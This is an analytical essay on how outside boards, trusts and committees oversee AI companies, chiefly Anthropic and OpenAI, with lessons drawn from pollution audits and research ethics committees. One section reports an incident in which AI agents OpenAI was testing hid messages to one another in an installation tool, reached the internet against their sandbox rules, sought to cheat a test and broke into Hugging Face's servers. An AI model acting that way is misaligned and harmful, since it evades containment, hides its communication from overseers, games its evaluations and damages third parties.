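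The trustees have not said publicly what they advised. They may have found the company's argument convincing, since pausing alone could well let a more reckless developer take the lead. They may also have objected and lost. Two months later they elected Narasimhan, and they have made no public attempt to restore the commitment, so it is more likely that they agreed with the change, or at least accepted it, than that they seriously disputed it. Outsiders would know what the trustees advised if Anthropic had to publish their advice whenever it changed its safety policy.

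## OpenAI: a safety committee of directors and panels of outside advisers

The directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 but could not make the dismissal last, even though they had the power to remove him directly. Anthropic's trustees would have to elect directors first, and they have never tried to remove a chief executive. OpenAI has since created a committee of directors that can hold back an AI model. It also has a council of outside experts that can only advise.

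### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a for-profit company to raise money, but the nonprofit's board of directors kept full legal control. Investors could not vote directors out. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They accused him of not being consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, later testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Other former directors also criticised Altman's honesty at the trial (Bloomberg, *Musk, Altman Management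 Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, 2026). Another director who had voted for the dismissal suggested in testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (Piedmont Exedra).

Altman was back in his job within a week, mainly because of pressure from employees rather than a court ruling or shareholder vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the directors resigned, and even Sutskever signed it. Many of them admired Altman, but they also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the buyers might well have backed out because of the turmoil.

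Microsoft made the threat believable. Three days after the dismissal, it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. According to a live blog by Lopatto and Field (2026), a Microsoft executive testified at the trial that the company had an approval right over some of OpenAI's transactions but no majority on its board, although it had supplied more than 90% of the initial investment. Microsoft hardly needed a majority, because it owned the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to much of its technology, so the staff could have quickly resumed their work there. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Some considered suing, but they would have had a weak case because the directors owed them so little.

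The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, since their mission did not require the company to survive. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same models without a nonprofit overseeing them. The staff's threat to leave therefore worked even on directors who did not care what the shares were worth. The directors had also explained the firing so badly that employees had no reason to put the board's decision ahead of their loyalty to Altman.

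WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused the dispute, not a worry about a product. Although the dispute was not clearly about safety, it changed who oversaw safety. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board, and Fortune (2024) describes those three as the members focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, kept his seat.

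### A committee with Altman, then without him

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and the company then dissolved the team. It had studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike complained that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

Less than two weeks later, the board of directors created the Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Altman, D'Angelo, the board's chair Bret Taylor and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, according to Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. It would make recommendations to the full board, so Altman would help write advice about his own management and, as a director, help decide whether to follow it.

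That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024 OpenAI took Altman off the committee and made Zico Kolter its chair. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had become an OpenAI director the month before (OpenAI, 2024). D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, alongside Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that the committee's powers would also grow.

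The most important new power was to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* presented this as the committee's own power, but OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the committee as overseeing launches "along with the full board". That wording left open what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors, including Altman, did not.

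OpenAI called the new committee independent. Heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* doubted this because all four members were also company directors, whereas the members of Meta's Oversight Board hold no other post at Meta. OpenAI was using the word in its corporate governance sense, in which a director is usually independent if he is not an employee and has no close business ties to the company. An audit committee of such directors would seem quite normal, but Heise wanted people from outside the board.

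Directors can see more than outsiders, and a board committee acts for the company when it stops a launch. But Kolter and his colleagues sat on the board with Altman, the chief executive they were checking, and the full board could change their mandate. They also knew what had happened to the last directors who opposed him. D'Angelo's membership is the best evidence that the committee was not simply a group of Altman's friends, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him.

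### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

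OpenAI gave up the original plan after they intervened. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. OpenAI set out its other commitments in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms. Those that most affect the safety committee are:

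- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get.
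- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025), but they may do more than that. Before October 2025, the board could weaken the committee it had created without telling anyone. Now it must tell a public official first. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, relies on the company and some of its shareholders to enforce it.

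The rule about shareholders is also unusually strict for a public benefit corporation, but it could be easy to satisfy. A director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can vote for a risky release and sincerely say he considered only the mission.

The introduction to *OpenAI*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, says the revised structure goes "a fair way towards protecting the original mission". Whitmer, who had campaigned against the first plan, remains unhappy with the result. He signed a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring. The report calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but says the nonprofit kept a critical responsibility in overseeing safety.

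The report's most serious complaint is that the nonprofit and the company share nearly all their directors. When the campaigners wrote it, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. To overrule the company, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would have to overrule themselves. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their two sets of duties, which seems a weak remedy. Their outside business interests are a further problem.

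The campaigners also point out that OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right, so outsiders do not know what counts as "safety and security". An earlier assessment by Not For Private Gain noted that the terms treat every decision of the committee as a safety matter. This makes it hard to argue that the committee has strayed into commercial questions once it acts, but it does not settle which of the company's plans must go to the committee.

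### Two formal delays

The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified at the Musk trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

This is sworn evidence, though it comes from the person with the most reason to present the committee as effective. On this evidence, the committee is the only body compared here that is publicly known to have used its formal powers to postpone the launch of an AI model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed, when, or for how long.

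The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI takes the committee seriously, or that the delays were too short to matter, as a week's wait for more test results would be. The committee has not had to show, at least in public, that it can hold back a finished model for months while a competitor sells a similar one. If it tried, it would face some of the same pressures as the board did in 2023, from employees with shares and investors who want revenue. But staff who threatened to resign when the board fired their chief executive are much less likely to resign over a late product.

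The committee also depends on the company for information. Lopatto and Field reported Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Those people work for the company's management, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money.

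Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that it has an oversight role. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can stop the company's releases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

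In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In most of these tests, the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had been leaving one another messages since May inside a tool for installing software, and they used the same tool to get online. Many were looking for ways to cheat on a very hard test.

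One team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those findings were. They had the tool rebuilt and the tests restarted, and within days the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

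A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". The statement describes the committee's role after the incident, but it is not public whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures or had any say in restarting the tests.

There is good reason to suspect that the committee had little to do with either. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. The committee has a natural chance to intervene before a release, because somebody has to bring it the test results. Internal experiments run all the time and offer no such chance. The committee's mandate covers model development, so it could have demanded rules for these tests, but it would first have needed to know that something was wrong. Kolter's right to information doesn't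 solve this, because it mostly entitles him to what the directors receive. If a warning never gets past a technical team, he is no more likely to see it than they are.

A duty to report every serious containment failure directly to the committee would help, as would an up-to-date policy. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework for launching models. Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough, since April 2025. The document therefore left out the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise it. The committee is probably partly to blame for letting it go out of date.

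That month OpenAI also paused parts of its work on Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The pause would be a much more impressive use of the committee's authority than a request for extra data, but it isn't clear that the committee was involved. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

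In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He said outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

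If Christiano stays off the company's board, he also seems to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that the attorneys general required by late October. California's text requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already in office in 2025, but Delaware's has no such condition.

The committee's newest problem is whether employees will talk to it. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they appealed to the committee and two other internal bodies. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside safety organisations, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons to dismiss people who work on safety.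 But the committee has few sources of its own, so it would suffer badly if employees are afraid to raise concerns. Management controls hiring and firing, so the committee probably cannot reinstate anyone. It could ask for written rules on what staff may tell outsiders, including the assessors who now work inside the company under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

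### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI's other body deals with its products' effects on mental health. By 2025 the company was facing lawsuits and public anger over users, some of them teenagers, who had killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. In October it announced a council of eight researchers and clinicians. They included David Bickham, who studies young people's use of media at Boston Children's Hospital; Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who works on mental health; and Robert Ross, a paediatrician who used to run a large health foundation. A later version of the announcement lists six. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology, is one of those missing, and it isn't clear why.

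The members had relevant knowledge, but none specialised in preventing suicide, as the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted. OpenAI also consults a separate, larger network of doctors, some of whom test how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council discusses how AI should behave in sensitive situations and what protections users need. Before the formal launch, OpenAI asked some members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. Their answers changed the tone of those messages. The announcement does not mention pay, a charter, fixed terms or a right to publish. It gives the council no vote on products, and OpenAI writes that it remains "responsible for the decisions we make".

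On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council's members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find a way to use it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder adds that the company had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

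At one point, OpenAI's system for estimating age mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which supported the worry about children. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that error rate would give as many as 12 million of them access to the feature. OpenAI answered that its system performed to industry standards, that no such system could be foolproof, and that the feature would produce only text. The company told the Journal that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right, according to Futurism.

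OpenAI kept working on adult mode for about two months after the council objected, though it postponed the launch. In late March, it shelved the feature indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that it was "on hold" (Business Today, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, the company wanted to wait for long-term research. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive. OpenAI was also cutting side projects at the time and had just given up its video generator, Sora.

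So the council got the result it wanted, but mostly because of the two groups that had brought Altman back in 2023. The council may have helped to persuade them, since the Journal's story made the council's warning public shortly before the reversal, and an investor would find it hard to ignore a phrase like "sexy suicide coach". But the warning became public only because somebody told a journalist. If the members' objections had stayed private, OpenAI could have launched adult mode and truthfully said that it had consulted experts.

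Advisers employed by the company can have an even weaker position. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported in August 2026 that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, had left without an announcement or a replacement. OpenAI said several of its teams handled ethics.

The safety committee might have been able to stop adult mode, because a feature that could expose millions of children to sexual conversations and might worsen the risk of suicide sounds like a safety matter. But the committee reviews dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it is unclear whether the unpublished contract extends its approval right to this kind of harm. OpenAI could connect its two bodies fairly easily by requiring that any unanimous objection from the Expert Council go to Kolter's committee before a launch.

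## Conflicts of interest and the rules meant to contain them

Every body described so far depends on the company it oversees for something its members value, such as money, information or their seats. The table compares who controls each of these.

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays them | Who informs them | Who can remove them | Who may publish | May members hold company shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
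| Google's 2019 council | Google | Nobody | Google | Google | Google, which promised a summary | Unclear |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Nobody, though DeepMind funded outside experts | DeepMind, and experts the panel hired | DeepMind, by ending the panel | The panel, once a year | Unclear |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon at first, then the board | Axon | Axon | Unclear | The board, except on unreleased products | Unclear |
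| Meta's Oversight Board | The trustees, after a vote of the board | A trust that Meta funds | Meta and the users who appeal | The trustees, after a two-thirds vote of the other members | The board | Unclear |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | The other trustees, at yearly re-election | Unclear | Not directly |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit's board | Unclear | OpenAI's management | The nonprofit's board | Unclear | Unclear |
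| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |

The many unclear entries are a problem in themselves, because outsiders can't allow for an interest they don't know about. But a conflict of interest is only a risk of bias. Axon chose and paid its first board members, and eight of the twelve still voted against its drone project.

### Pay and the hope of another term

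Board members who want to keep their pay have a reason to avoid displeasing whoever can end it. Axon paid its members at most $15,000 a year, which probably meant little to a law professor, but the six-figure pay on Meta's board could be a large part of a member's income.

A company can avoid this problem by not paying board members, but Schuett and colleagues consider that reasonable only for boards that require little work. Few qualified people would spend half their week reviewing AI models for free. Those who did might care a lot about the prestige of the seat, which the company also controls.

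A company can't take back money already in a trust after an unwelcome ruling, but it can withhold money it hasn't yet paid in, as Meta's Oversight Board learned in 2026.

Fixed terms and a rule that allows removal only for cause, such as misconduct, stop a company from dismissing a critic before their term ends. If terms are renewable, though, whoever decides on renewal can decline to reappoint a critic. A single long term would solve this, but a poor member would stay for years, and a good one would have to leave just as they had learned the job.

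Staggered terms protect the board as a whole by limiting how quickly a company can replace its members. A company that could fill only one seat a year on a five-member board would need three years to replace a majority. Staggered terms also make it slower to fix a board that has become too friendly to the company, and they don't help if the company can close the board.

Members can also choose their own successors. Schuett and colleagues think this makes a board more independent, because a company that fills the vacancies can gradually change the board's direction. But the company usually picks the first members, who may then choose people like themselves.

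According to Fortune (2026), Altman selected OpenAI's current board of directors, though D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, is at least a partial exception. Fried, a critic interviewed by Fortune, doesn't expect the current directors to do anything reckless soon, but argues that a governance structure has to work for decades, including under successors who are "not as congenial". That is a good reason not to rely on the current members' integrity instead of rules.

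### Shares, grants and later jobs

Shares create a more direct conflict than fees because their value can move with the board's decisions. A trustee with $1 million in a company's stock would lose $50,000 if delaying a model cut the share price by 5%. Anthropic says its trustees, who can't own its shares directly, are paid only for their service.

A ban on one company's shares doesn't cover related investments. A trustee with shares in Amazon or Google, for example, would still gain slightly from Anthropic's success, because both companies have invested in it. A trustee with shares in a rival would have an incentive to hold back Anthropic's models. A company could extend the ban to rivals, big investors and members' spouses, but a broad enough ban would exclude anyone with an ordinary pension.

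Public companies often pay directors partly in stock, so the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects may have a financial stake that the trustees lack.

Research grants are harder to ban because ethics boards recruit academics, and AI companies fund a good deal of academic research. The money usually goes to a university, so a rule about personal payments doesn't cover it, even when a member's laboratory depends on it. The usual remedy is disclosure, which takes little effort and lets outsiders judge the member's advice. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and it only helps if someone reads it and acts on it.

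Recusal works best for narrow conflicts. A member whose laboratory has a grant from the company's health division can sit out a vote on a medical product, but a member who hopes the company will hire them has a conflict in every vote and can't sit out all of them. That hope also leaves no record, so colleagues would have to rely on the member to admit it.

A cooling-off period bars board members from working for the company for a year or two after they leave. It would have delayed Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to a senior job at the company. Such a rule is easier to enforce if the company promises not to hire former members than if members promise not to apply. Even then, one of the company's investors could hire them instead. A strict rule would also put off candidates in the middle of their careers.

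### Information and the wish to keep it

A company can influence even honest board members by choosing what information they see. Schuett and colleagues warn that managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' too negative, and they expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms. They also suggest that some board members could join project teams or attend directors' meetings as liaisons. A liaison would hear about problems earlier, but might find it harder to recommend stopping a project after getting to know the people behind it.

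Members also want to keep their access to company information, which those who resigned from Axon's board had to give up. Even without a threat from the company, members can guess that a troublesome board will get shorter briefings. Recusal and stock bans can't remove this conflict because every member shares it.

A written right to documents makes members less dependent on the company's goodwill, though they can ask only for documents they know about. Publishing the board's advice and votes probably helps more. If a charter required the board to publish its advice and the vote count after six months, members who kept giving way to management would have to do so in public. Schuett and colleagues note that Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings but not its meeting minutes, although it has sometimes let reporters attend.

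Complete openness would have a cost too, since Axon would probably have shown its board fewer unreleased products without the members' confidentiality agreements.

### One conflicted member on a board of five or eleven

A single conflict of interest can do more damage on a small board. Anthropic's trust has five seats, while Axon's ethics board had 11 members in 2019. If each board needs more than half its members for a quorum and decides by a majority of those present, as Schuett and colleagues say Meta's Oversight Board does, and the other members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, a member with a conflict is more likely to cast the deciding vote on the five-seat board.

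| | Board of 5 | Board of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | 3 | 6 |
| Votes needed when only a quorum attends | 2 | 4 |
| Allies the conflicted member then needs | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that the conflicted member's vote decides the result | 50% | 31% |
| Votes needed when everyone attends | 3 | 6 |
| Allies the conflicted member then needs | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that the conflicted member's vote decides the result | 38% | 25% |

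When three members of the small board attend, the conflicted member's vote decides the result if the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote. When six members of the larger board attend, a motion needs four votes, so the conflicted member decides the result if exactly three of the other five are in favour. This happens in 10 of 32 cases. With full attendance, the conflicted member decides the result in 6 of 16 cases on the small board and 252 of 1,024 on the larger one.

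The percentages are only illustrations, because real members persuade one another and don't vote at random. Expanding a board from five members to 11 dilutes a conflict that only one or two members have, but not one that all members share, such as being paid by the company.

Recusal can achieve little. Suppose all five members of a board attend a vote on stopping a release, and the member with a conflict of interest would vote against stopping it. Those who want to stop the release need three of the other four votes. If the conflicted member withdraws, they still need three, because a majority of four is three. An eleven-member board has the same problem, since they would need six of the other ten votes in either case.

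Recusal is a better safeguard on a board that must approve a release than on one that can only object. If a five-member board must approve the release and the conflicted member supports it, the company needs only two of the other four votes. If that member withdraws, it needs three.

Withdrawal can also leave the board unable to decide. If three of five members attend and one withdraws, the remaining two fall short of a quorum of three, unless the rules still count the member who withdrew.

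### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There don't seem to be any experiments on AI ethics boards, but economists have tested what happens when paid reviewers stop depending on the firms they review. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably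 not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
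- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They were especially unreliable on airborne particles, where they reported 93% of plants as compliant although repeat measurements showed that 59% were over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible.

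The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. But in Gujarat, auditors became much more honest when honesty no longer cost them business.

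About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

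The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

The finding about honesty is relevant to AI companies because most of them choose their own reviewers. The same firms behaved so differently under the two systems, which is a reason not to rely on board members' good character. But the effect on an ethics board would probably be smaller, because audits were the firms' business, while most board members have another career and a reputation to protect.

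The effect on pollution carries over less well to ethics boards. Plants cleaned up because a regulator that could close them was reading the reports, and no such regulator reads an advisory board's reports. Another team could also check an auditor's measurement by repeating it, but nobody can check in that way whether a board was right to call a model safe enough.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that higher pay would have changed little without the repeat measurements.

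Members' pay from Meta's trust doesn't depend on their individual rulings, but nobody checks the members' accuracy, so the Gujarat results only weakly support that arrangement. Randomly assigning new people each year would work badly for an ethics board because members need time to understand the company. The Gujarat study suggests longer assignments where a reviewer has to learn a client's business.

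### A fictitious study and three research ethics committees

Medical research is a closer comparison, because its reviewers also judge whether a risk is acceptable. American law requires an institutional review board to approve clinical trials of experimental drugs and devices, and some of these boards are private businesses. Many federal agencies follow a policy that requires a board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds and no conflicts of interest in the project they review.

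Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had tested the system. Investigators invented a medical device company with only a mailbox for an address. They forged a researcher's medical licence and wrote a vague plan to test a surgical product on women, which BioWorld identifies as Adhesiabloc. The product did not exist, but The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that the investigators based it on a real one that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withdrawn from the market.

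The investigators sent the plan to three private committees, chosen because they required little initial paperwork. One committee approved it unanimously after small changes, such as a simpler consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device, and nobody at the committee checked the agency's public database.

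The other two committees asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the forged licence.

Coast IRB was the committee that approved the study. Congressman Bart Stupak accused it of caring more about its finances than about patients, BioWorld reports. Coast replied that the GAO had used fraud to deceive it, and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. Coast announced its closure soon afterwards, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

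The GAO also set up a fictitious committee and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The federal health department added the committee to its online register without checking the details. Three employees at the department handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month. A public register of AI ethics boards would likewise be of little use without enough staff to check its entries.

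Three committees chosen for their light paperwork can't show how common careless reviews were. Two of them did the job well despite being private businesses, so commercial pressure doesn't always lead to careless reviews. But a company that wants an easy approval needs to find only one lenient committee. The policy on conflicts didn't prevent this, because it covered members' interests in a project but not the committee's interest in keeping its customers.

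An AI company with one permanent ethics board chooses its reviewers when it picks the first members, so it can't look for a more lenient board before each release. The risk of companies choosing lenient reviewers would grow if several outside boards competed to review AI models, which could happen if Meta's Oversight Board and others start working for AI developers.

The GAO's method may be more useful than its result. An outside body could occasionally include a fictitious risk report in a board's papers and see whether the members noticed a serious flaw in it. This would be a rough substitute for Gujarat's repeat measurements, though it would test members' care and competence more than their willingness to oppose the company.

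### Whether philanthropic money solves the problem

Schuett and colleagues think philanthropists are the only plausible funders of an ethics board besides the company itself. If philanthropists paid for the board, the company could no longer threaten its budget. But the company might still appoint the members and decide what they see, and donors have interests of their own.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. Such ties do not prove that the panel was lenient, but they are harder to notice than a payment from the company. A board that replaces company money with donors' money may therefore only make its conflict less visible.

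The overlap between AI companies and the funders of AI safety work will probably grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and OpenAI's nonprofit owns a large stake in the business. Both could become major funders of work on AI safety, and the value of their gifts would rise and fall with the value of the companies. Other donors may dislike AI companies so much that a board they fund becomes unfairly hostile. A mix of unrelated donors who disclose their investments and commit money for many years would reduce these risks, but the board would still have to persuade them to give again when the money ran out.

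Gujarat found an alternative that doesn't need donors. After the state adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, J-PAL reports, plants still paid for their audits at a fixed price, but they could no longer choose the auditor or pay more for a favourable report. An AI company's own money would be much less of a problem if an outside body set the amount and chose the board's members. Gujarat's regulator imposed its terms on the plants, but an AI company would have to agree to such terms voluntarily unless a government imposed them.

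## Proposals for a binding independent board over frontier AI companies

In 2026 several writers asked frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, to voluntarily accept an outside board whose decisions would bind them. Most of them are members of Meta's Oversight Board, which would gain from the idea. Meta has cut the Oversight Board's funding and may end it after 2028. Engadget pointed out in April that working for another company would make the Oversight Board more credible and could bring in new money.

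This is a reason to be careful with the members' claims about their own record, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong. The members know better than most people where such a board struggles, and some of their admissions hurt the board's chances of finding new clients.

### What the proposals ask for

In March a founding member of the Oversight Board set out seven demands in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published by Just Security. The article cites Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as evidence against trusting companies. Its evidence against trusting governments includes the US Defense Department's labeling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which some commentators saw as political retaliation.

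The most detailed proposal came in July from two other members, the American constitutional lawyer Kenji Yoshino and the Brazilian technology lawyer Ronaldo Lemos. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) responded to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for both legislation and stronger self-governance.

| | Just Security, March | Yoshino and Lemos, July |
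|---|---|---|
| Power | Binding decisions | Binding decisions on some matters; a public reply to advice on the rest |
| Members | The body chooses them after open nominations | The body controls its membership; fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause |
| Money | An industry-wide fund, or another source that doesn't depend on one company | Funding that the company cannot take back |
| Rules to apply | No particular text | Standards that the company cannot change for convenience |
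| Timing | Guidance before harm spreads | Accountability before a catastrophe |
| Publication | Decisions and how the company carried them out, in plain language | Decisions with reasons, and the company's response |

The proposals differ most on funding. Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, but the board still depends on one company. An industry-wide fund would reduce that dependence, though someone would have to make the companies pay into it.

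They also differ on expertise. The March article asks for fewer lawyers and more engineers, behavioural scientists and public health specialists. Yoshino and Lemos want members from many parts of the world but do not ask for technical skill, which is a strange omission for a body that would oversee AI developers.

In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, another member, criticised the text that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. In September, she drew on her experience at the Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require, in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Similarly, a company could commit itself to a board before it has a finished model that it badly wants to sell.

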